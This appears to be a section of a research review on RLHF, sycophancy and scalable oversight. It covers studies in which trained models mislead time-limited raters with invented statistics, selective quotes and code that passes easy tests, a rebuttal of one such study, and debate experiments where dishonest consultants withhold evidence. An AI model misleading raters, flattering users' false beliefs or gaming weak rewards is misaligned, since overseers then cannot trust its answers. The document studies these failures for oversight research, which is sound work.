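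The same researchers retrained a few open models. Rewarding results that favoured the company didn't significantly increase false claims, while training for honesty reduced them. This is some evidence that a self-serving reward does not always teach a model to lie. But the training was small in scale, and the reward was for serving the company rather than pleasing the customer at once.

Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, had six models sell products to a scripted buyer who asked five factual questions. A fixed rule classed each answer as accurate, misleading or false. Product quality affected the share of misleading and false answers about three times as much as whether the instructions demanded honesty or permitted manipulation. Stronger sales incentives in the instructions made almost no difference. As in Liang and colleagues' marketplace, the pressure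 to mislead came mainly from the facts about the product, since an honest answer about a defective one would lose the sale. GPT-5.5's answers hardly changed with any of these conditions. Across five tasks, however, a model's rank on one barely predicted its rank on another, so a model that behaves well when handling refunds may not do so when selling.

These tests measured how existing models behave. None repeated the marketplace training on a current model or measured what real users would reward. Naveed and Fain (2026) come closer to measuring this in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They created four versions of an assistant by varying the instructions given to GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy before agreement, two were told to be agreeable to different degrees, and one had no special instructions. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to accept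 a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version was right 82% of the time, the one with no special instructions 60%, and the most agreeable one 9%.

Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of the versions and 198 others get feedback on emails they had written. People rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. The quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly. The agreeable versions were rated no higher than the ordinary one. A company that trained on such ratings would still reward the model for moving away from the version that best resisted pressure. The ratings can't show whether people disliked being contradicted or just the way the assistant did it, which a company would need to know before deciding what to change.

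## Question answering in which approval rose and accuracy did not

The customers in Liang and colleagues' marketplace could not check what the assistant told them because they could not see the table of product features. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people the means to check answers, but only a few minutes to do so. After RLHF, people approved more of the models' answers, but the answers were hardly more accurate. Other researchers later found serious flaws in the training, which limit how far the result applies to ordinary RLHF.

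### Three minutes with a long passage

The questions came from QuALITY, a reading test whose passages average about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words. Each question had two options, the correct answer and the wrong answer with the most votes from earlier readers. The model, Llama-2-7B, picked an option and wrote an argument for it.

Wen and colleagues trained the model with two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on verdicts from an earlier debate experiment, in which people judged arguments about the same reading test. The general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users submit requests and compare two models' answers.

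For the programming task, Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote short programs for problems from a collection called APPS. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem, 34 on average. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how people checked programs in a pilot study. People wrote only two or three simple tests each, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise.

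The evaluators were better qualified and better motivated than many raters. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 45 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and kept 35 after dropping those who did badly in a trial, especially by agreeing blindly with the model. Evaluators had three minutes per question and earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. For the programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. They earned between $1 and $9 per verdict, depending on whether they were right and how confident they were. No evaluator knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

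The *false positive rate* in the table is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as right.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

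Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a different mix of questions can't explain the rise. In every setup, at least seven in ten evaluators made more mistakes after the model was trained, so the rise doesn't come from a few gullible evaluators either.

The reading model was right about half the time, and an evaluator who guessed at random would have been wrong in 50% of cases. When the model was trained with the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than that. The figures imply that they approved about two-thirds of the trained model's wrong answers and only about half of its correct ones. This may be partly because the wrong option was always the most tempting one available.

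### How much the time limit mattered

The evaluators used their full three minutes for both versions of the reading model. Reading a whole passage at 240 words a minute would take about 15 minutes, so most of them can only have searched it for relevant lines. Three to five people with no time limit had determined which option was correct, which suggests that careful readers could usually find the answer. But Wen and colleagues didn't vary the limit, so their study can't show how many of the evaluators' mistakes the limit caused. They point out that ratings used to train and advertise models often come from anonymous users who may spend only a minute on them.

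*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, a 2026 experiment, varied how much time participants had, although they were not rating AI answers. Participants with enough time were better at evaluating relevance, trustworthiness and stance, and access to a language model did not add to this benefit. Among those with enough time, participants who could use a language model throughout scored 34% on trustworthiness, compared with 44% for those who had none.

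How much time raters have should matter less for a dodge like the library reply. A rater who thinks to compare it with the manager's objection can do so in under a minute, without searching a long document.

### How the wrong answers persuaded people

One question in the reading task was about redirecting funds to open-access journals, which are free to read. The correct option was that this could improve the publications overall. Both before and after RLHF, the model chose the wrong option, which was that it would bring publishers more money.

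Before RLHF, the model argued that publishers would no longer need to charge readers and could therefore spend the money they would have made from subscriptions. This argument makes little sense, but it does address publishers' income. After RLHF, the model instead quoted economic studies, including an estimate that open access would add $16 billion a year to the American economy. The evaluator agreed, explaining that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

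The decisive doubt about the wrong option is whether publishers would gain, and the trained model's reply did not address it. Wen and colleagues class the reply's statistics as invented, but real ones would not have supported the conclusion any better, because a national economy can grow while publishers lose money. The reply in effect answered whether open access is good for the economy and presented this as an answer about publishers, so it was evasive as well as wrong.

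The model already tended to invent evidence before RLHF, but that evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, the invented evidence was more convincing. The trained model also quoted real lines from the passage selectively, which could mislead even someone who looked them up. Numbers and quotations may be especially persuasive to people with too much to check. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluating several language models relied heavily on an answer's length, formality and number of citations, and reported feeling overwhelmed by the work.

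The trained model's arguments were also more consistent. Before RLHF, the model sometimes began by arguing for one option and ended by arguing for the other, which evaluators noticed. Afterwards it argued for one option throughout, and its errors were harder to find. In answer to another question about journals, it wrote that "hybrid" journals let authors pay to make an article open access and therefore use "green" open access. An evaluator called this reasonable logic, although the second statement doesn't follow from the first.

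In the programming task, wrong programs written before RLHF typically failed the first test an evaluator tried. Wrong programs written after RLHF could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests and still fail most of the official ones. They were also harder to read, with fewer functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely more on their tests. This follows quite directly from the reward, because a model trained to pass two easy tests is likely to write wrong programs that people accept after trying a few easy tests.

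### What the reward model could not see

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (December 2025), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe trying to build on Wen and colleagues' code. When they repeated the training, the reading model learned to choose the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of questions. Even the published starting model chose B 88.5% of the time.

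Chandna and colleagues then found that the model was rarely given enough of the passage to answer, because the code cut the text to at most 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened passages and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough to answer the question. For 86% to 88% of questions, it did not. In those cases, the model being trained could only guess, and it could get a higher reward by making its guess sound good.

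The reward models were given even less information. They scored each answer from the question, the two options and the argument, without any of the passage. Their scores could therefore reflect only how plausible the argument sounded, not whether a quotation was real or an answer correct. Chandna and colleagues say that the paper never mentions this. An appendix table does list the reward models' inputs without the passage, but it also omits the passage from the inputs of the answering model, which was given part of it, so a reader could hardly have learned of the problem from that table.

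Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern for the general reward, without human evaluators. The reward model's scores rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before choosing an option. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

To separate the effects of these changes, Chandna and colleagues also ran the new model and prompts with the text withheld again, so that the answering model received only a shortened passage and the reward model received none of it. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the text clearly mattered a great deal. But accuracy no longer fell as the scores rose, so missing text alone doesn't reproduce the original pattern. In their summary, they attribute the pattern entirely to the missing information, which is more than this test supports.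 Their definition of the problem also requires accuracy to fall, so it would exclude a run in which scores rose and accuracy stayed the same, which is close to what Wen and colleagues reported.

Chandna and colleagues had enough computing power to rerun only one of the three setups. They argue that the task-specific reward model must have the same defect, since it never saw the passage either. The programming result is harder to dismiss. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They also didn't show people any of the new answers. A reading model that is right 72% of the time gives fewer wrong answers, but people might find those just as convincing.

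Wen and colleagues from the original study replied that they had intended the flaws in the reward. They called their work a model organism, a simplified system built to study a problem. They said the reward model lacked the passage because real people with limited time can't check a long article for every answer. They added that popular training software commonly cuts long texts, and that companies with less computing power than the leading labs may do it too. They also said they had never instructed the model to deceive anyone or deliberately rewarded deception.

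This is a reasonable defence of running such an experiment, but the paper presented its method as "a standard RLHF pipeline". The comparison with hurried people is also imperfect. Wen and colleagues' evaluators could search the passage for three minutes, while the reward model had no access to it. The people whose judgments were used to train the task-specific reward model couldn't read the whole passage either, but they had a tool that showed which quotations were genuine.

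In one of their tests, Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct, and accuracy rose while the false positive rate increased much less. The flawed reward therefore probably did teach the models to mislead people, as they argued. The remaining dispute is whether the flaw came from weaknesses in human judgment, as the paper suggested, or from withholding the text needed to judge.

### What survives for ordinary RLHF

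The results about the evaluators don't depend on why the model learned to argue as it did. Paid, screened readers with the passage in front of them accepted more than four in ten of the model's wrong answers before RLHF and about two-thirds after it. A developer who used their verdicts as training data would count many persuasive errors as successes.

The study gives much weaker grounds for thinking that ordinary RLHF makes a model more persuasive without making it more accurate. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in products trained on users' ratings. But they doubt that Wen and colleagues' figures show how strong the incentive is when developers use paid raters and give their models enough information.

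The incentive should be strongest where raters can't see what they need. *When Your AIs Deceive You* proves that deception is one of two ways RLHF can fail when people observe only part of what happened. The evidence against a dodge, however, is all in the conversation. A reward model scoring the library reply also receives the manager's objection, so it has enough information to detect that the café is missing from the reply, even if it doesn't use that information.

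### Convincing support for a mistaken belief

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether raters could resist convincing falsehoods written by a model. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as that the sun is yellow when viewed from space, and prepared two replies to a user who believed each one. One reply explained why the user was wrong. To produce the other, they told a model to deceive people subtly, generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They did not select the correct replies this way, so the comparison favoured the false ones.

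The false reply about the sun raises an obvious objection, that the sun looks white in NASA's photographs, and answers that the cameras have special filters that change the colour. This answer is untrue, but it does address the objection, and a reader could come away thinking the matter was settled.

Five crowdworkers compared the two replies for each misconception. They could not look anything up, and their instructions asked only which reply was better. They usually preferred the correct one, but less reliably for harder misconceptions, meaning those that the AI model Claude 2 rated as more likely to be true. In the hardest of eight groups, the average crowdworker chose the false reply more than 35% of the time, according to an earlier version of the paper. Sharma and colleagues caution that some of the supposed misconceptions may be true, which would make the raters look worse than they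 were.

If raters had chosen the false reply 35% of the time in every pair in that group, training on their choices would still have discouraged false replies. In the idealised calculation with β at 0.1, the odds of those replies would have fallen by a factor of nearly 500. Training would favour a false reply only where most raters chose it, but the 35% average may include several such cases.

Sharma and colleagues' figure for the reward model used to train Claude 2 is more worrying because it counts misconceptions rather than individual choices. For 45% of the hardest misconceptions, this reward model scored the false reply above the explained correction, so training would push towards the falsehood in those cases. It scored the false reply above a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time. A bare correction is responsive and true, but it gives the user no reason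 to believe it, so a rater might also prefer a fuller reply.

The crowdworkers had no stake in the misconceptions, but a user who already believes one may be easier to convince. Sharma and colleagues also analysed 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared for Anthropic, and found that matching the user's beliefs was one of the better predictors of which reply people chose. However, no single feature changed the probability of a reply being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

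### Newer evidence and missing labels

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined this question using three collections of ratings, including Chatbot Arena and the Anthropic data. The preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the difference varied in size between collections. The largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. The pressure to agree therefore seems to depend on the topic, whether the user is right and how developers collect the ratings.

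No published study appears to have repeated Wen and colleagues' human evaluation with a current model. A stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes on the same passages, as the rerun with Llama 3.1 suggests, but its arguments for wrong answers might also be more convincing.

Such a repeat would also need to record whether each answer's argument addressed the question, which Wen and colleagues did not. They recorded whether each answer was correct and whether people approved it. The argument about hybrid journals addressed the question but was wrong, while the statistics about the American economy didn't address it. The false positive rate includes both kinds of error, so its rise can't be read as a rise in dodging. Readers who know the correct option and have time to read the passage could separate the two kinds by judging whether each argument bears on the choice between the two options.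 Comparing the approved wrong answers from before and after RLHF would then show whether the model had learned to change the subject or only to make wrong arguments more convincing.

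## One-sided explanations, two-sided explanations and debate

The evaluator who took statistics about the American economy as proof that publishers would profit had heard only the model's side, with no opponent who could have challenged that inference. Several teams have tested whether hearing an opponent helps people judge answers, using anything from a paragraph of counter-arguments to a debate of several rounds. Their work is part of *scalable oversight*, the search for methods that help people judge AI work they could not reliably check on their own.

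### Arguments for and against an answer

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared five ways of presenting an answer. They gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges, so most participants could follow an explanation but not solve the problem. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct verdict.

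One group of 25 people saw only the answers. Four other groups of 25 each saw the answers plus one addition: the model's reasoning trace (the long working it writes before answering), a summary of the trace, an explanation arguing that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it. A different model wrote the last two afterwards.

| What people saw | Accuracy | Answers judged correct | False trust rate | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
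|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 53.8% | 57.3% | 47.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 60.4% | 64.5% | 41.9% | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 56.2% | 58.5% | 43.6% | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Supporting explanation | 58.3% | 66.0% | 43.9% | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 60.4% | 57.3% | 40.9% | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The *false trust rate* is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. The last column gives the false positive rate.

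Readers of the trace and readers of the two-sided arguments were equally accurate overall but made different errors. Given 100 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, readers of the trace would accept 75 of the correct answers and reject 46 of the wrong ones. Readers of the two-sided arguments would accept 68 and reject 53. Both groups would judge 121 of the 200 answers correctly. Compared with people who saw only the answer, readers of the trace would accept many more correct answers and the same number of wrong ones, while readers of the two-sided arguments would accept about seven more correct answers and reject about seven more wrong ones.

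The two-sided arguments look safer for a user about to act on an answer, since they led people to accept fewer wrong answers. The difference matters less for training, because a reward depends on how much more often raters approve correct answers than wrong ones, and that gap was 21 points in both groups.

All these differences are small for groups of 25. Each group made about 200 judgements, so the 6.6-point gap between the answer alone and the two-sided arguments has a standard error of about 5 points, even if we treat every judgement as independent. Palod and colleagues also overstate their result when they call two-sided arguments the only format that really helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones. In their figures, all four kinds of explanation raised accuracy and lowered the false trust rate.

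They also asked whether each explanation had helped people understand how the AI reached its answer. People said yes for 83% of the supporting explanations, 72% of the two-sided arguments, 64% of the summaries and 57% of the traces. But the supporting explanations couldn't have shown how the model reached its answer, because another model wrote them afterwards. If raters chose between a supporting explanation and a two-sided one on this basis, and chose at random when they found both helpful or neither, they would pick the supporting one about 55% of the time. In the idealised calculation with β at 0.1, that would multiply its odds by about 8. So training on perceived helpfulness could make a model less likely to mention the case against its answer.

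### Reasons that do not support the conclusion

Some one-sided explanations are easier to resist than others. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 589 people to rate how true 20 statements were. An AI system then told them whether each statement was true or false, sometimes deceptively, and they could revise their ratings. Some participants got only this verdict, and others also got an explanation of it.

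Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest explanations or false verdicts with no explanation did. But when a deceptive explanation was logically invalid, meaning that its reasons only appeared to support its conclusion, people found it less credible and so were less deceived by it.

An explanation can be logically valid but have a false premise, as in "Sunday opening always raises visits, so it will raise yours." Another may start from a true premise that doesn't support the conclusion, as in "Children enjoy story hours, so Sunday opening raised the visits next door." The second is closer to a dodge, so the result is mildly encouraging. Readers seem to notice some reasons that miss the point, at least when they are presented as proof of a stated claim. The library reply would be harder to catch because it contains no claim that the rota proves anything about the café.

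### Reading tests in which debate did not help

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to oversee AI. Two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides who is right. The proposal depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie. The judge also doesn't have to notice every omission, because the other side has a reason to point it out. For example, an opponent of the library assistant would bring up the café.

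Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, tested a simple version of debate. They used QuALITY, the reading test that Wen and colleagues later used, and hired writers to argue for either the correct option or a tempting wrong one. They then gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with the passage to choose between the two options. The workers did better with short quotations the writers had picked than with the passage alone. Adding the writers' arguments to the quotations did not clearly improve their results further.

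Each writer had worked without seeing the opposing argument. If one left out a damaging fact, the judge would learn of it only if the other happened to mention it. Parrish and colleagues suggested that debate might need rebuttals to work, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested them in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They told writers to respond to the opposing argument rather than just make their own case. Sixteen judges, selected for their accuracy, had up to five minutes for each verdict. They chose correctly 74.8% of the time with quotations alone and 72.2% of the time when they also had arguments and rebuttals, a difference that was not significant.

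Even writers with these instructions did not always address the opposing argument. One question asked whether the alien ship in a story was mainly concerned with delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, the correct option, or to bounty hunters, the wrong one. A writer defending the correct option noted that the story never mentions bounty hunters. In the rebuttal, a writer said that this argument hid the masters' ill intent, since they had set a trap, and called them "likely bounty hunters from context clues". Almost any captor might set a trap, so the rebuttal barely addressed the objection about bounty hunters.

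When hiring writers, Parrish and colleagues graded trial rebuttals on how fully they addressed the opposing argument. The five grades ranged from "not at all" to a top grade for rebuttals that identified a relevant weakness and gave evidence against that point. Researchers could use almost the same scale to grade an assistant's replies to objections.

### Debates about a hidden story

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, got a better result by changing several things at once. Their debaters, many of them from a university debating team, could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that the software had checked. After each round, the judge could comment or ask questions, then chose whether to accept a small penalty for another round.

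They compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for one option. That option is wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, with one person judging one persuasive source that may not be telling the truth.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues replaced the human debaters with copies of GPT-4-Turbo, which argued for three rounds. Some human judges could ask questions between rounds, while others read a finished transcript.

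| Experiment | Judge's time with the story | Could the judge ask questions? | Could debaters answer each other? | Accuracy without debate | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Up to 5 minutes | No | One rebuttal each | 74.8% (quotations alone) | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues | None | Yes | Until the judge stopped | 74% (consultancy) | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | None | Only some judges | For three rounds | 78% (consultancy) | 88% |

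The comparisons are not equally demanding. Parrish and colleagues compared debate with quotations presented without arguments, whereas in consultancy an expert tries to mislead the judge half the time. Debate may look good in the last two rows partly because consultancy is such a weak baseline. In Khan and colleagues' study, though, debate also did far better than the 60% that people scored without help.

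Judges in the consultancies had difficulty discovering omissions by asking about them. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the wrong verdicts on consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. When asked for evidence on the other side, a dishonest consultant could say that the story contained none. An honest consultant might give the same answer, and without an opponent the judge had little way to tell the difference. In feedback sessions, judges learned not to trust consultants merely for engaging with their questions.

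The ability to ask questions doesn't explain the success of debate either, since Khan and colleagues' judges were equally accurate whether they could question the debaters or only read the transcript. The quotations may have mattered more. In the same researchers' tests with AI judges, accuracy was much higher with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, and lowest with arguments alone. This fits the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues, in which quotations helped people and arguments did not. An opponent may help a judge largely by supplying evidence that the other side would have left out, rather than by reasoning about it.

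Khan and colleagues also tested the effect of making models better at winning approval. They had a model write up to 32 versions of an argument and kept the one that another model found most persuasive. This made an AI judge less accurate when it heard from a single consultant, because the selection helped consultants most when they were defending wrong answers, but more accurate when it heard debaters argue against each other. This result is the strongest argument here for adding an opponent to training, although the experiment selected among arguments rather than training a model, and used a task where judges could trust the quotations.

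### What happened to unanswered points

Debate should also penalize dodging, because the judge ought to mark down a side that ignores a good objection from the other. Two of the studies provide some evidence about this, because the researchers read the debates that judges got wrong and noted what had happened.

Michael and colleagues found that 21% of the wrong verdicts followed debates in which the honest debater had not responded to the other side. That is about five debates, since their percentages imply 24 wrong verdicts. Khan and colleagues reported the same problem in 26% of their wrong debate verdicts. Perhaps the judges noticed the missing response and held it against the honest side. But neither team counted how often this happened in debates that judges got right. If it happened just as often in those, it made no difference to the verdicts.

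Some of the other errors in Michael and colleagues' debates show that judges don't always use an opponent's help. In 38% of the wrong verdicts, the judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater. In 25%, the judge stopped after the opening statements, before either side could answer the other, presumably because the matter felt settled.

Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as a debater. Judges gave it an average of 1.6 for how well it engaged with its opponent's arguments (on a scale from 1 to 5), and gave human debaters 2.5. Judges were no more accurate after debates between copies of GPT-4 than after consultancy with it (78% against 80%). The low engagement may be one reason, but GPT-4 also quoted much less new evidence than people did.

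Other experiments suggest that rebuttals are not always needed. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges were as accurate after one turn of debate, which allows no rebuttals, as after two. Models trained to win debates still helped judges more than a pair of models trained as consultants, even though a one-turn debate and a pair of consultants look identical to the judge. Training against an opponent may therefore have improved the arguments, even when nobody could rebut them.

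### When the judge is another model

In the reading tests, the debaters had a story that the judge could not see. A person who rates an AI answer can usually see the whole exchange, so debates without hidden information are a closer comparison. Kenton and colleagues studied these in 2024, with weaker AI models judging stronger ones on mathematics, coding, logic and questions involving images. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) write in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's gains over consultancy in that study were smaller than in the reading tests, and were weak or absent when the judge could see the same information as the debaters. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports that in the same study oversight broke down when the ability gap between judge and debater became too large. In some debate studies, the judge could ask questions between rounds. Elasky and colleagues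 tried that in a preliminary test, found no significant effect on accuracy and left it out.

In their own experiments, one model proposes a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle and defends it. A critic then says whether it agrees and why. Unlike a debater with an assigned side, the critic can endorse the solution. A weaker model sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decides whether the solution is correct.

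The critic helped in three of the five model pairings tested. In those three, it reduced the judge's false positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with consultancy, and the judge rejected correct solutions about as often. A useful critic gave the judge something specific to check, such as an input that would make the program fail.

In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions. The judges also handled the criticism badly. Elasky and colleagues reviewed a sample of correct verdicts by one of these judges, gpt-oss-20B. It did its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It tended to summarise the critic's objection as one more opinion instead of testing it. With only five pairings, the researchers can't say whether better critics would have been enough or whether these judges would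 have ignored them too.

Elasky and colleagues then removed the later speeches, so that the judge saw only the solution and the critic's first response. In the three successful pairings, 94% to 99% of the verdicts stayed the same. The proposer's reply hardly mattered to these judges, presumably because they could check the criticism themselves. A developer could save money by stopping the debate after one independent critique.

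A critique of this kind might work well against dodges, because a rater can check a specific claim such as "This reply never mentions the café" by rereading a page. Elasky and colleagues tested only tasks with definite right answers, so their results don't show whether a critic would point out such an omission without being asked to look for it.

### Readers who start with the wrong belief

Judges in the reading tests usually had no opinion about the story beforehand, but real raters often do, and they may also defer to the system they are judging. *Confirmation bias* (2025) warns that people are more likely to defer inappropriately to an AI system when they believe it knows more than they do.

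In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known scientific and technical subjects. About half began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Each person chose between two more specific statements, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. In the debates, two copies of the model each had three short turns and could respond to earlier rounds. The participants read a finished transcript, so they could not ask questions.

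Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate (p = .028), but did not change significantly among people who read a consultancy (51.3% to 48.8%). This is evidence that an opposing argument can correct a mistaken belief, but it is weaker than it looks. The debate group happened to start lower, so it had more room to improve. Its final accuracy works out to 53 of 92 people, which is not clearly better than chance. The two groups finished 9 points apart, with a standard error of about 8.

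Pooling several people's verdicts seemed to help more. When Carro and colleagues combined the judgements of small groups in a vote weighted by each person's confidence, accuracy after the debate was 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another didn't improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. If raters miss different things, a vote can cancel some of their errors, but not when most of them miss the same dodge.

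AI judges gave mixed results. Reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold the false general beliefs. Under that instruction, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4% to 20% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13% to 8%. A model told to believe something is not much like a person who really believes it, but developers would still need to test the particular AI judge they plan to use.

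There are also early results from training models through debate. According to Carro and colleagues, Kenton and others reported in 2026 that it reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on an AI judge's ratings. Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score without doing what the developers wanted. Wells and colleagues found that debate training improved accuracy in mathematics, but that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

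### Mistakes that neither side can find

Debate depends on the honest side being able to show the judge what is wrong with the other side's argument. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran debates between people in 2020, mostly on physics questions with counterintuitive answers, and found cases where the honest side could not do this. They called this problem *obfuscated arguments*. As Michael and colleagues describe it, a dishonest debater gives a long argument with many parts. Both sides know that the conclusion is false, but neither can confidently say which part is wrong.

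Suppose an adviser uses a chain of 100 estimates to forecast that Sunday opening will hugely increase library visits. A rival has seen Sunday opening tried elsewhere and knows the forecast is far too high. One estimate is wrong, but the rival can't tell which. If the rival picks one at random to challenge, it has a 99% chance of being sound. The adviser then defends it well, and the judge concludes the adviser has met the objection.

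In this exchange, the rival made a specific objection and the adviser answered it directly and correctly, but the forecast is still wrong. In Pollock's terms, the rival has a good rebutting objection to the conclusion but can't find the undercutting objection that would show where the argument fails.

The judge can't solve the problem by accepting "there must be a mistake somewhere" as a winning reply, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about any long argument, including a sound one. Michael and colleagues did not find this to be a significant problem in their debates, but their debaters could settle many disputes by quoting a short story. They note that judges can limit the harm by reporting low confidence when a debate is too complicated to follow.

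Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a more ambitious remedy in *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (2025). A prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives each one a probability of being true, without having to find which claim is false. The prover then picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low. The two sides repeat the process on the corresponding claim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge.

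In the library example, the rival could give each of the 100 estimates a 99% chance of being right. If we treat them as independent, the chance that all of them are right is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

The rival has now cast serious doubt on the forecast without knowing where the mistake is. To win, the adviser would have to pick out a probability that is clearly wrong. An adviser who doesn't know which estimate is false can't do that reliably, because 99% is a reasonable probability to give each estimate. In an ordinary debate, the adviser's ignorance protected the bad argument, but here it doesn't.

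The same arithmetic can hurt an honest prover. Suppose all 100 estimates are right, but the rival again gives each of them 99%. Each probability is only one point too low, but together they reduce a certain conclusion to 37%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore prove their guarantee only for cases where the honest side's argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the probabilities make little difference to the conclusion. A forecast based on several independent surveys might be stable when a chain of 100 estimates would not be. But some true conclusions may have no stable argument that anyone can find, and an honest prover could lose defending them.

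This is a mathematical result about idealised players, not an experiment with human judges. It does suggest one way to make dodging harder, since the estimator has to put a number on every claim the prover offers. But the prover chooses which claims to offer. If the library assistant broke its case for Sunday opening into claims about rotas, story hours and letters to schools, the estimator could rate every one of them accurately without the café coming up. Someone would still have to ask whether those claims together show that Sunday opening brings in visitors.

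## Reward models that score an answer with little regard to the question

In the last stage of RLHF, the assistant learns only from the reward model's score, with no opponent to repeat an objection it ignored and no rater to notice the omission. Even if raters rejected every dodge they saw, the assistant could still learn to dodge if the reward model had learned to penalize something else that the rejected answers had in common.

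A reward model can easily learn to score answers with little regard to the question, because both answers in a training pair usually respond to the same *prompt*, meaning everything the user wrote before the answer. Suppose raters prefer a careful reply about the café to a rambling one because the careful one deals with the objection. A reward model that gives high scores to short paragraphs and a calm tone will rank that pair correctly, and perhaps thousands of others, without using the prompt. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, argue that ordinary training overlooks the prompt, and that reward models may therefore generalise poorly to unfamiliar requests. They split the score into a part that depends on the answer alone and a part that depends on the prompt as well.

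Rogers and Norton kept the candidate's speech the same and changed the question. Preference data instead compare different answers to the same question. They rarely pair one answer with two questions, where it is a good reply to one and a dodge of the other, although that comparison would most directly teach a reward model that the question matters.

A reward model can learn to favor a feature that appears in only a small share of the preferred answers. In *RRM* (2024), the researchers added the words "Sure, here is the response:" to about a tenth of the preferred answers in a training set. They used reward models to pick the best of several answers, some of which began with the same words. The phrase misled an ordinary reward model more than it misled one trained with the researchers' remedy, which adds training pairs that match answers with answers to other prompts.

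### What comparisons cannot determine

In the Bradley–Terry model, a rater's choice depends only on the gap between two scores. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, spell out what this leaves open. Take any reward model r and add a term c(x) that depends on the prompt x but not on the answer:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

For two answers A and B to the same prompt, the new gap is

[r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

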